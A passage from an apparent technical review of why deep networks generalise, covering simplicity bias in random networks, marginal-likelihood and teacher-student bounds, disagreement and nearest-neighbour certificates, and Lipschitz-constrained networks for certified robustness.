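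### Lower error without a usable bound

These measures are also far too high to serve as guarantees. With 10,000 FashionMNIST images and a learning rate of 0.01, one of the PAC-Bayes measures that Zhang and Louis consider among the more reliable was at least 3.6 with Adam and about 12 with SGD, both well above 1, the highest possible error rate. If the norm and sharpness stayed the same, reducing 3.6 to 0.05 (five percentage points) would take about 52 million images. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this problem on MNIST by minimising the bound, which ordinary weight decay or dropout does not do.

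Regularisation is still worth using, since it clearly improved Inception's accuracy on ImageNet. But a developer who wants a performance guarantee for such a network would get it from the network's accuracy on the held-out images used to measure that improvement, not from the norm of its weights.

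## Whether networks favour simple functions without help from the optimiser

Switching from SGD to Adam can greatly change a network's weight norms while barely affecting its accuracy. This may be because the bias towards functions that generalise comes mostly from the architecture. Under this hypothesis, a network with randomly drawn weights computes a simple function far more often than a complex one. The architecture would then act as a soft bias towards simple functions before training begins, and any training method without a strong bias of its own would usually find a simple function that fits the data.

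### The functions that random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network that takes seven bits as input and returns one bit, with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

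The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. On the fitted curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, whereas each function would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all were equally likely. If the curve continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can show only the top ten of those orders. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

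To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity based on how well the string compresses. A function that always returns 0 has very low complexity, while a typical function whose outputs are chosen by coin flips hardly compresses. All the high-probability functions had low complexity.

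This agrees with an earlier result from algorithmic information theory. For a broad family of maps from inputs to outputs, the probability that a random input produces the output f is at most

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. Here the random input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function the network computes. The inequality is only an upper limit, so a complex function must be rare but a simple one need not be common. It also doesn't prove that any particular map is biased, which is why the experiment was necessary.

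Larger networks can express too many functions to count, so Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and looked at 250 labellings produced by a four-layer convolutional network with random weights. The labellings with higher estimated probability were simpler, meaning that fewer images lay close to a boundary between labels.

### How strong the preference has to be

The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a mild preference for simplicity is not enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function. If each function of complexity K has a probability near 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a weaker preference, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them.

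In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the preference for simple functions by raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. They used ten-layer tanh networks, which produce more complex functions when the weights are larger. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones. When the target was simple, these networks, after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, made many more mistakes on the other 64 than networks with small starting weights. Both did badly on very complex targets.

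In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues set a hard limit on complexity and discarded every learned function above it. For a learner that chose uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data, error rose in proportion to the limit, as the finite-class bound would suggest. For the network with the stronger bias towards simple functions, error barely changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, so the bias made the limit unnecessary.

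Larger starting weights also change how SGD behaves, so worse accuracy alone does not prove that the preference among random networks is responsible. Mingard and colleagues have better evidence for the seven-bit problem. They predicted how often training would find a function of each complexity by multiplying the share of random networks at that complexity by (1 − error)ⁿ, the chance that a function fits n random examples. Neither quantity involves SGD. For the error, they used the five most accurate functions they found at each complexity. The predictions closely matched the trained networks at both weight scales and for three different targets. Larger starting weights also hurt accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those networks were too big for the same check.

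### The marginal-likelihood bound

A PAC-Bayes bound can make direct use of this preference if its prior is a distribution over functions instead of weights. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set S correctly, a quantity called the *marginal likelihood*. Suppose a learner keeps drawing random networks until one fits every training example. This excludes the functions that do not fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the divergence from the prior is exactly ln(1/P(S)). For yes-or-no labels and n examples, the bound on the expected error of such a network is

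−ln(1 − true error) ≤ ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

If random networks matched the true labels no more often than coin flips do, P(S) would be 2⁻ⁿ and the bound would be slightly above 50%. The bound is therefore informative only if random networks favour the true labels.

Nobody can measure P(S) for a realistic training set by sampling random networks, because the probability is too small. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it by treating the network as infinitely wide. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network form a *Gaussian process*, which means that on any set of inputs they follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances depend only on the inputs, the architecture and the scale of the weights. On sets of ten MNIST images, where direct sampling is possible, the Gaussian process gave almost the same probabilities as a real network.

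The table shows their results for 10,000 training images, with the ten classes of each dataset merged into two groups of five.

| Dataset | Convolutional, test error | Convolutional, bound | Fully connected, test error | Fully connected, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

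The bounds are loose, and the last one is vacuous, but they order the datasets correctly. They also rose with the measured error as Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the labels. The 13.4% bound implies that a random convolutional network labels all 10,000 MNIST images correctly with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, compared with about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ for coin flips. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the estimated probability is lower than for coin flips.

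*Generalization bounds for deep learning* proves a version of the bound for individual networks rather than their average. Adding ln(1/γ) to the numerator and slightly changing the logarithmic term makes the bound hold for all but a fraction γ of the random networks that fit the training data. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound tracked differences in error between datasets and between some architectures. It also gave good estimates of how fast error falls as the training set grows. Zhang and Louis likewise found that the bound's slope against the number of examples was steepest for MNIST and flattest for CIFAR-10, as was the slope of the measured error.

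The bound ignores the optimiser by construction, so it avoids the large swings of the weight norms but can't be used to compare training recipes. The Gaussian process's covariances are fixed before training, so it also leaves out *feature learning*, in which training adapts a network's internal layers to the data. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that feature learning can strongly affect how quickly error falls on some datasets.

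The computed bounds are not strict guarantees either. Valle Pérez and colleagues noticed that their method for calculating P(S) from the Gaussian process seemed to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bound too low. The theorem also concerns a randomly drawn network that fits the data, whereas people deploy networks trained with SGD or a similar method.

### Copies of a small network inside a large one

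Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, avoid using the Gaussian process. They assume that a small network, the *teacher*, labels every input correctly, and count how many settings of a larger network, the *student*, compute the same function.

Suppose the teacher has 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, the student has 1,000 hidden units, and every weight takes one of four values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if ten of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. This fixes 10 × 101 + 990 = 2,000 weights. The remaining 99,000 weights lead into units that have no effect on the output, so they can take any values. At least 4^99,000 settings therefore compute the teacher's function, and random weights produce it with probability at least 4^(−2,000), or about e^(−2,773).

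A student network with a true error above 5% has a probability of at most e^(−0.05n) of fitting n training examples without a mistake. With 56,000 examples, the inaccurate networks that still fit make up, on average, at most e^(−2,800) of all settings. Exact copies of the teacher are about e²⁷ times as common as these, so a randomly chosen network that fits the data almost certainly has an error below 5%. The finite-class bound for the student, which has 101,000 weights, would require about 2.8 million examples for the same guarantee.

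In general, if p is the probability that random weights reproduce the teacher's function, a random fitting network has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

( ln(1/p) + 3 · ln(2/δ) ) / ε

The saving is smaller in deeper networks. An unused unit has a weight to every copied unit in the next layer, and all of these weights must be zero, so the number of fixed weights per layer is about the teacher's width times the student's. If each unit has its own scaling factor, as in many networks with normalisation layers, setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off. The number of fixed weights is then close to the size of the teacher, plus a term proportional to the student's width.

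This argument resembles a compression bound, except that the small network only has to exist, and nobody has to find it. But the result can't certify a trained model, because nobody can calculate p without knowing the teacher's size.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The count requires weights that take a limited number of values. If weights are continuous, a random draw has zero probability of matching even one of the teacher's weights exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only for two-layer networks, using an assumption about how far the data lie from the teacher's boundaries.

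Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version for ReLU networks of any depth. They let each copied weight vary within a small interval. To switch off the unused units, they give them strongly negative biases and small incoming weights from the copied units. The resulting networks compute nearly the same function as the small one and fill a positive volume of the space of weights. For a randomly chosen network that fits the data, the error is at most of order

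w · d · W · D / n

Here W and D are the width (units per layer) and depth of the large network, w and d are the width and depth of the small network that explains the data, and n is the number of training examples. "Error" in this theorem means the share of new inputs on which the network's numerical output is off by more than a chosen tolerance. The formula leaves out logarithms and constants, including a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

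With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000. The VC dimension of the full class is on the order of the number of weights times the depth, which is roughly 10 million times 10, or 100 million. The theorem therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 500.

But the omitted factors are large. The small network must keep computing nearly the same function when its weights change slightly, and the effect of a change can multiply from layer to layer. The general theorem therefore replaces d with (d + 2) times a logarithm. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, this raises the figure from 200,000 to about 5.8 million, which still omits an unspecified constant. The figure for the full class would also rise, so the advantage remains, but the guarantee would probably need millions of examples to be informative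 about this network.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter up to m of the training labels by a limited amount, and the learner must still fit every label. The rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds to the small network a second component that produces a narrow spike at each altered example and is zero at all the others. The combined network fits the altered labels and remains small enough for the counting argument. This network appears only in the proof, so the randomly chosen network need not contain these spikes.

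This explains how a network can fit some wrong labels and still be accurate elsewhere, but the bound is weak. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about W times that share, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is therefore vacuous unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. The theorem for a fixed share also requires the network's depth to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

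### Whether a small network explains real data

Nobody knows how small the teacher could be for photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so they calculated how small a perfect teacher would have to be for their formula to give the test errors of real ImageNet networks. To guarantee an error of 30% for ResNet-18 with two-bit weights, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights in total. For ResNet-50 and an error of 25%, it could have a twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 weights.

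At two bits each, 241,000 weights take up about 60 kilobytes, and a teacher of that size would have to classify every image correctly. The best ImageNet compression bound with a prior fixed in advance comes from a 46-kilobyte network that misclassified more than 70% of its training images. This makes the assumption that such a teacher exists look doubtful for ImageNet, though it does not refute it. Small networks are much harder to train than large ones, as Buzaglo and colleagues note, so suitable weights could exist even if no known method can find them.

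Buzaglo and colleagues have a version of the result for imperfect teachers, but the number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which is 20 times as many when ε is 5%. Madhow and Wang similarly cover targets that small networks can only approximate, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary.

### Trained networks compared with random ones

The evidence that training resembles random sampling comes mostly from small problems. For the seven-bit network, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often training found each function with a Gaussian-process estimate of how often random sampling would find it. The two agreed well, with some scatter, for Adam and for a variant of SGD. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task. Mingard and colleagues report that a comparison they published with others in 2021 found approximate agreement for many datasets and architectures.

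In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues compared networks trained with SGD to networks found by a method they called Guess and Check, which draws random networks until one fits the training data. They reported that the two kinds generalised about equally well, and concluded that the optimiser's bias was a secondary effect.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They trained small convolutional networks on 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for random networks that fit the training images. Such large weights make the outputs large, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network fits the data, and training effectively stops. With the standard, smaller starting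 weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of the random networks stayed the same, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their predictions.

Both the architecture and the optimiser contributed. Guessing would give an error of 50%, compared with about 17% for random networks that fit the 16 images and about 4% for networks trained with well-initialised SGD. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fit the data, and further training improved almost all of them. Mingard and colleagues allow for such effects, saying that their theory addresses why large networks generalise at all, not how to improve a network that already does.

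The two sources of bias depend differently on the size of the network. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, whereas random networks that fit the training data did about equally well at every width. The narrowest network could represent an accurate function, since it learned one from 400 images, but SGD did not find one with fewer. Extra depth made the random networks generalise worse, and it made SGD-trained networks worse or left them unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets had at most a few dozen images.

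The width result makes it harder to explain the accuracy of large networks by random sampling. Developers make networks wider partly because accuracy improves, but in these experiments the improvement came from SGD. Madhow and Wang's bound gets worse in proportion to the width, so it can show at most that extra width does limited harm.

Other evidence also suggests that the optimiser matters. Madhow and Wang cite a 2025 study by Yotam Alexander and colleagues in which gradient methods did better than random sampling on matrix factorisation, the problem of recovering a table of numbers as a product of smaller ones. For linear classifiers, gradient descent provably approaches the largest margin, a bias that random sampling lacks. An optimiser can also find networks that fit the data but generalise badly, even if such networks are rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe earlier work by Wu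 and colleagues, who used an attack dataset to push the error of a standard network from a few percent to nearly 100%.

A direct comparison at realistic scale is impossible because randomly drawn networks almost never fit a large training set. If a random network were no better than coin flips at labelling images, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 draws on average. For the 10,000 MNIST images, the estimated probability implies around 10⁶²⁰ draws. Evidence about larger training sets therefore depends on approximations such as the Gaussian process.

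The results for random networks could lead to a guarantee for trained ones, even if SGD does not sample evenly. Suppose someone proved that SGD never finds a function more than e¹⁰⁰ times as often as random sampling does. With 10,000 examples, setting γ to e^(−105) in the marginal-likelihood bound would then give SGD less than a 1% chance of returning a network that violates the bound, and would raise the bound by only about one percentage point. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* acknowledges that a fully rigorous bound for trained networks would require further analysis of how SGD behaves.

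## Certificates that use data kept out of training

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to a modified version of the network, while norm bounds apply to the original network but are too loose to be useful. Two 2026 papers obtain useful bounds for the original network by comparing its predictions with those of other models on inputs outside its training set. These inputs don't need labels, but other parts of both methods do.

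### Borrowing a guarantee from another model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, pair the network they want to certify, the *target* f, with a *surrogate* h that already has a good bound. If f mislabels an input, then either h mislabels it too or the two models give different answers. It follows that

true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree

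Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the second term, because checking whether two models disagree does not require the correct label. These inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data, and neither model may have trained on them. The exact binomial calculation for test errors then gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate. Suppose the surrogate has a certificate of 3% and disagrees with the target on 10 of 1,000 inputs. With 99% confidence, the true disagreement rate is at most about 2%, so the target's error is at most about 5%. In an experiment on MNIST, more than one or two thousand unlabelled images hardly tightened the bound.

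The proof does not depend on the size of f or how it was trained. But even with unlimited data, the right-hand side exceeds the target's true error by twice the probability that only the surrogate is wrong, plus the probability that both are wrong with different answers. To be useful, a surrogate must therefore be right on almost every input that the target gets right.

### Sample compression and Pick-To-Learn

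Some of the surrogates have PAC-Bayes or description-length bounds. Others have bounds based on *sample compression*, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. These bounds apply to models that depend on only a few of their training examples, such as the SVM.

If training on k of the n examples reproduces the model exactly, the other n − k examples can serve almost as a test set. They are not quite a test set, because the learner saw all n examples before it chose which k to keep. The bound pays for this choice with a union bound over all C(n, k) ways of choosing k examples from n. For classification error, with probability at least 1 − δ,

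true error ≤ error on the other n − k examples + √( (ln C(n, k) + 2 · ln(k + 1) + ln(2√(n − k)/δ) + 0.5) / 2(n − k) )

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 17 percentage points for a model that depends on 100 of them and 43 points for one that depends on 1,000. Picking the 100 at random before looking at the data would leave the other 9,900 as an ordinary test set with a margin of 1.2 points.

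According to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), deep networks had no sample-compression scheme until Dario Paccagnan and colleagues proposed Pick-To-Learn. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) sets out the steps. The method computes an initial network's loss on every training example, moves the example with the highest loss into an initially empty set, and trains the network on that set. It repeats this until the network correctly classifies every example outside the set. (A later version can stop sooner and counts the remaining mistakes in the bound.)

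Pick-To-Learn also has its own, much tighter bound. If it stops with 100 of 10,000 examples in the set and no mistakes on the rest, this bound is about 1.3%, compared with about 5.6% for the sharpest general sample-compression bound. The improvement is possible because deleting an example that the method passed over would not change which examples it selects.

### Results for images and product reviews

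Bazinet and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They set aside 10% of the training images for validation and 20% of the rest to measure disagreement. The table gives the 99% confidence bounds on the target's error.

| Source of the surrogate's own bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Short description | 3.45% | 35.06% |
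| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Best other rule for choosing a subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| *Measured test error of the target* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

These are large improvements on earlier bounds for unmodified networks. A norm-based bound exceeded 100 million percent on MNIST. Khoat Than and Dat Phan's bound divides the possible inputs into regions, but Bazinet and colleagues point out that its regions came from the training data, which seems to violate the theorem's conditions. When the regions came from the disagreement set instead, the bound was 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of 90%.

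The best results rely least on theory. The random-subset surrogate trains on part of the labelled data and uses the rest as a test set. The description-length surrogates do nearly the same. Their compressed part takes up only 30 to 40 bytes because almost all the learning took place in earlier training on 20% of the MNIST data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data. On CIFAR-10, the description-length surrogate had a certificate of 20.15%, and its disagreement with the target added another 14.9 points.

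For text, the targets were GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model, both trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates learned to imitate them on a large set of unlabeled reviews, using adapters of about two kilobytes. The same reviews were also used to measure disagreement, so the surrogate's description length must appear twice in the bound.

The main results are for the Huber loss, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and has a maximum of 0.18 in this setup. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, and GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. A model that always gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.08, so the GPT-2 bound is vacuous by the usual comparison with guessing, although Bazinet and colleagues call both bounds non-vacuous. Their bounds on the error rate are below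 50% for both models.

### Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the surrogate from the network itself. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and a final linear layer converts this into a label. The paper replaces the final layer with a *nearest-neighbour rule*, which has no weights to train and gives a new image the most common label among the k training images whose representations are most similar to its own.

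To test the rule on labelled data that the network has not trained on, the method uses *cross-fitting*. It divides the data into five parts, called folds, and trains five extra networks, each without one of the folds. The full network, which people will use, trains on everything. For each fold, the method then measures three rates:

- the *neighbour error*, the share of the left-out examples that the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels,
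- the *readout gap*, the share of the same examples on which the rule and the fold's network disagree,
- the *instability*, the share of new unlabelled inputs on which the fold's network and the full network disagree.

If the full network is wrong about an input, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong, or the rule disagrees with the fold's network, or the fold's network disagrees with the full one. The error of the full network is therefore at most the sum of the true rates of these three events. To allow for sampling error, the bound replaces each measured rate with an upper limit from the same kl inequality that tightens PAC-Bayes bounds. With 10,000 examples per fold, the right-hand side of that inequality is about 0.0017 for the first two rates, which accounts for the choice among five folds and seven values of k.

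The table gives results for networks trained from scratch, with 95% confidence.

| Network | Dataset | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 95.5% |

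For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the three rates as 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. Allowances for sampling error account for most of the remaining 3.7 points.

Göring and colleagues compare their CIFAR bounds with those Lotfi and colleagues obtained using a prior chosen without data. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds of 16.6% and 44.4%, which use a prior built from part of the training data, are a fairer comparison because cross-fitting also tests on left-out labelled examples. By that comparison, Göring and colleagues' main advance is that their certificate covers the unmodified network.

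A simpler version of the method uses a network trained on other data and keeps its weights frozen. The nearest-neighbour rule is the classifier, so only the neighbour error remains. Göring and colleagues tested this version with features from DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using 40,000 labelled ImageNet images as possible neighbours and 10,000 more as test images. The rule's error was 20.9%, and the bound was 23.1%. The bound is a test-set bound with a small allowance for choosing k, and it applies to the nearest-neighbour rule, not to a network's own output.

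The same method gives an error bound of 20.1% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 65.8% for one with random weights. The two networks have the same number of weights, so the difference comes entirely from what the first one learned. The random network still does better than guessing, but Göring and colleagues do not compare it with a nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over guessing is due to the architecture.

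### Destroying the class geometry

In a network with a low neighbour error, images of the same class lie close together in the last hidden layer. Göring and colleagues call this *local class geometry* and tested whether a network can generalise without it. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and added a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the average squared cosine similarity between the hidden-layer activations of two training images with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the penalty pushes images of the same class apart. It does not directly constrain the network's outputs.

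Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. The nearest-neighbour rule also got worse. The same happened with four activation functions, although the timing varied.

Göring and colleagues conclude that class geometry is a cause of generalisation, not just a correlate. Their experiment shows that a network can fit its training set without this geometry and then fail on new images. But the penalty acts on every hidden layer and encourages the network to treat each training image as unrelated to the others in its class, which is close to asking it to memorise them. The experiment also used only one random seed. The results are therefore weaker evidence that class geometry explains why one ordinary network generalises better than another.

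### Where inductive bias enters

Neither proof assumes anything about the architecture, the optimiser or the way images relate to their labels. The bounds hold even for a network with random weights or ruined class geometry, but they are large in those cases. Inductive bias affects the bounds only through the measured rates. With a bias that suits the data, training groups similar images together and produces similar networks when a fifth of the data is left out, so all three rates are low.

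On CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4% for ResNet-50 and 95.5% for the fully connected network. Not all of this difference is due to architecture, because only the ResNet trained on randomly cropped and flipped images.

A developer can use a measured certificate without knowing which bias helped, which is not true of the theorems about symmetric architectures, but the certificate does not identify that bias. Such certificates use extra data and models, so they do not contradict Gastpar and colleagues' theorems about universally tight bounds. They are still loose when the surrogate is poor or training is unstable.

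### Comparison with an ordinary test set

If labelled data are available outside the training set, the test-set bound is simpler and usually much tighter. Göring and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without their labels and obtained a bound of 12.4% for ResNet-50. With the labels, the test-set bound is below 4.7% at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-100, the test-set bound is about 20%, compared with their 44.6%.

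Far fewer labels would be enough. Bazinet and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a test error of 5.84%, so it would typically make about six mistakes on 100 images. That would give a test-set bound of about 14% at 99% confidence, which is lower than the 17.36% from the best surrogate.

The nearest-neighbour rule makes the bound looser than it needs to be, even without a separate test set. The left-out folds have labels, so one could measure the error of each fold's network directly and add only the instability. If that error were 5% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the bound would be about 8%.

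One argument for these certificates is that unlabelled data are cheaper. This is true, but the saving is small if labelling 100 images gives a better result. It matters more when labels are very expensive, or when the only labelled data are those the target has already trained on and nobody can obtain more. (The frozen-feature version does not have this advantage, because it needs labelled examples for testing.)

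Cross-fitting lets the final network train on every labelled example, but it requires five extra training runs, which Göring and colleagues acknowledge is a considerable computational burden at the scale of ImageNet. With 50,000 images, holding back a few hundred for testing should hardly affect accuracy. Holding back data hurts more when labels are scarce, but the certificate is then weak. With 500 labelled examples, each fold has 100. Even if the nearest-neighbour rule and the fold's network made no mistakes on them, the first two terms would add up to more than 23%, whereas a test set of 100 examples with no mistakes gives a bound of 3%.

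The better argument is that the separate terms help locate the source of error. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the neighbour error contributes 43.7 points to the bound, the readout gap 20.2 and the instability 35.4. This suggests that the network learned poor features and that these features depended heavily on which images it was trained on.

Göring and colleagues also used the first two measures to study *double descent*, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get larger. They trained ResNet-18 at widths from 1 to 32 times the smallest, with some labels wrong in two of the three series. The neighbour error fell steadily with width. Only the readout gap peaked, near the size at which the network could just fit its training set, so the rise in test error came from the final layer. This finding is useful, but they measured both rates on labelled test images, so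 the diagnosis works equally well alongside a test set.

Gastpar and colleagues agree with Nagarajan that held-out data do little to explain generalisation. They want a bound that predicts how learning algorithms behave in many conditions and helps researchers design new algorithms. By that standard, the new certificates are closer to measurements than to explanations, since nobody can compute them before training the networks. The nearest-neighbour version still narrows the question of why networks generalise to why training places images of the same class together, which Göring and colleagues leave open.

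Disagreement bounds are more clearly useful when a developer wants to replace one model with another. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of DistilBERT and GPT-2 to four bits to save memory and time. For the best four-bit version of each model, the bound on disagreement with the original was about 2%, so the replacement can raise the error rate by at most about two percentage points. This comparison requires no surrogate or labels, and it works even when both models are too large for a useful description-length bound.

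## Constraints that hold for every input

A hard constraint can guarantee a property for every input, not only on average. If every function in the hypothesis class has the property, the trained network has it too, because training can only return a function from that class.

The weak premise is that the property is worth having. Somebody has to choose a property simple enough to build into a network, and such a property is rarely the same as giving the right answer. Besides symmetry, researchers have mostly worked on limiting how fast the output can change with the input, preventing it from falling when a chosen input rises, and keeping it inside a permitted set.

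### How far an input can move before the answer changes

For many trained image classifiers, an attacker can find a change too small to see that alters the predicted class. The altered images are called *adversarial examples*. A designer can rule them out within a known distance by controlling the network's *Lipschitz constant*. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

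‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ · ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Suppose F gives one score per class and the highest score decides the prediction. Moving the input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most L · r. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 · L · r, with the worst case being that one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the margin between the top two scores, so

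certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, computing this radius takes a single run of the network.

For example, suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image a score of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog". The margin is 0.35 and the radius is about 0.25. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the network would still answer "cat" after an attacker changed one colour value of one pixel by 63 of the 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by about one level each.

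A large margin does not show that a network is robust if its Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Keeping the constant at one

The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer the constant is the spectral norm, and for ReLU it is 1. In an ordinary trained network this product is usually far too large to give a useful radius, and its size also makes norm-based generalisation bounds too loose to be useful. Designers therefore try to give every layer a constant of 1, typically by using *orthogonal* matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

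One method penalises departures from orthogonality. This is only a soft bias, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal and the constant is not exactly 1. A stricter method trains a matrix θ without restrictions and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns exchanged. The result is orthogonal for any θ. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. A third method starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that each step follows the curved surface of orthogonal matrices.

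The activation function matters too. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both of its layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2 even though |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *GroupSort*, an activation that sorts values in small groups, avoids this gap. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

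### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. The best results of 2025 came from BRONet, a convolutional network introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved on them with a network that has up to two billion weights and no convolutions. It mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels by one place, which leaves lengths unchanged. The table also includes two unconstrained networks from earlier sections for comparison.

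| Dataset | Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, unconstrained | none | 95.7% | none |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
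| ImageNet | Inception V3 (2016), unconstrained | none | 77.8% | none |

All the constrained networks on CIFAR-10, and BRONet on ImageNet, also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model.

These radii are small. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one level moves it by 55/255, more than the usual radius of 36/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values, so the same radius allows a uniform change of less than a tenth of a level.

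A theorem guarantees the radius for each image, but the percentages are measured on a test set, so they have the usual sampling uncertainty and apply only to images from the same distribution.

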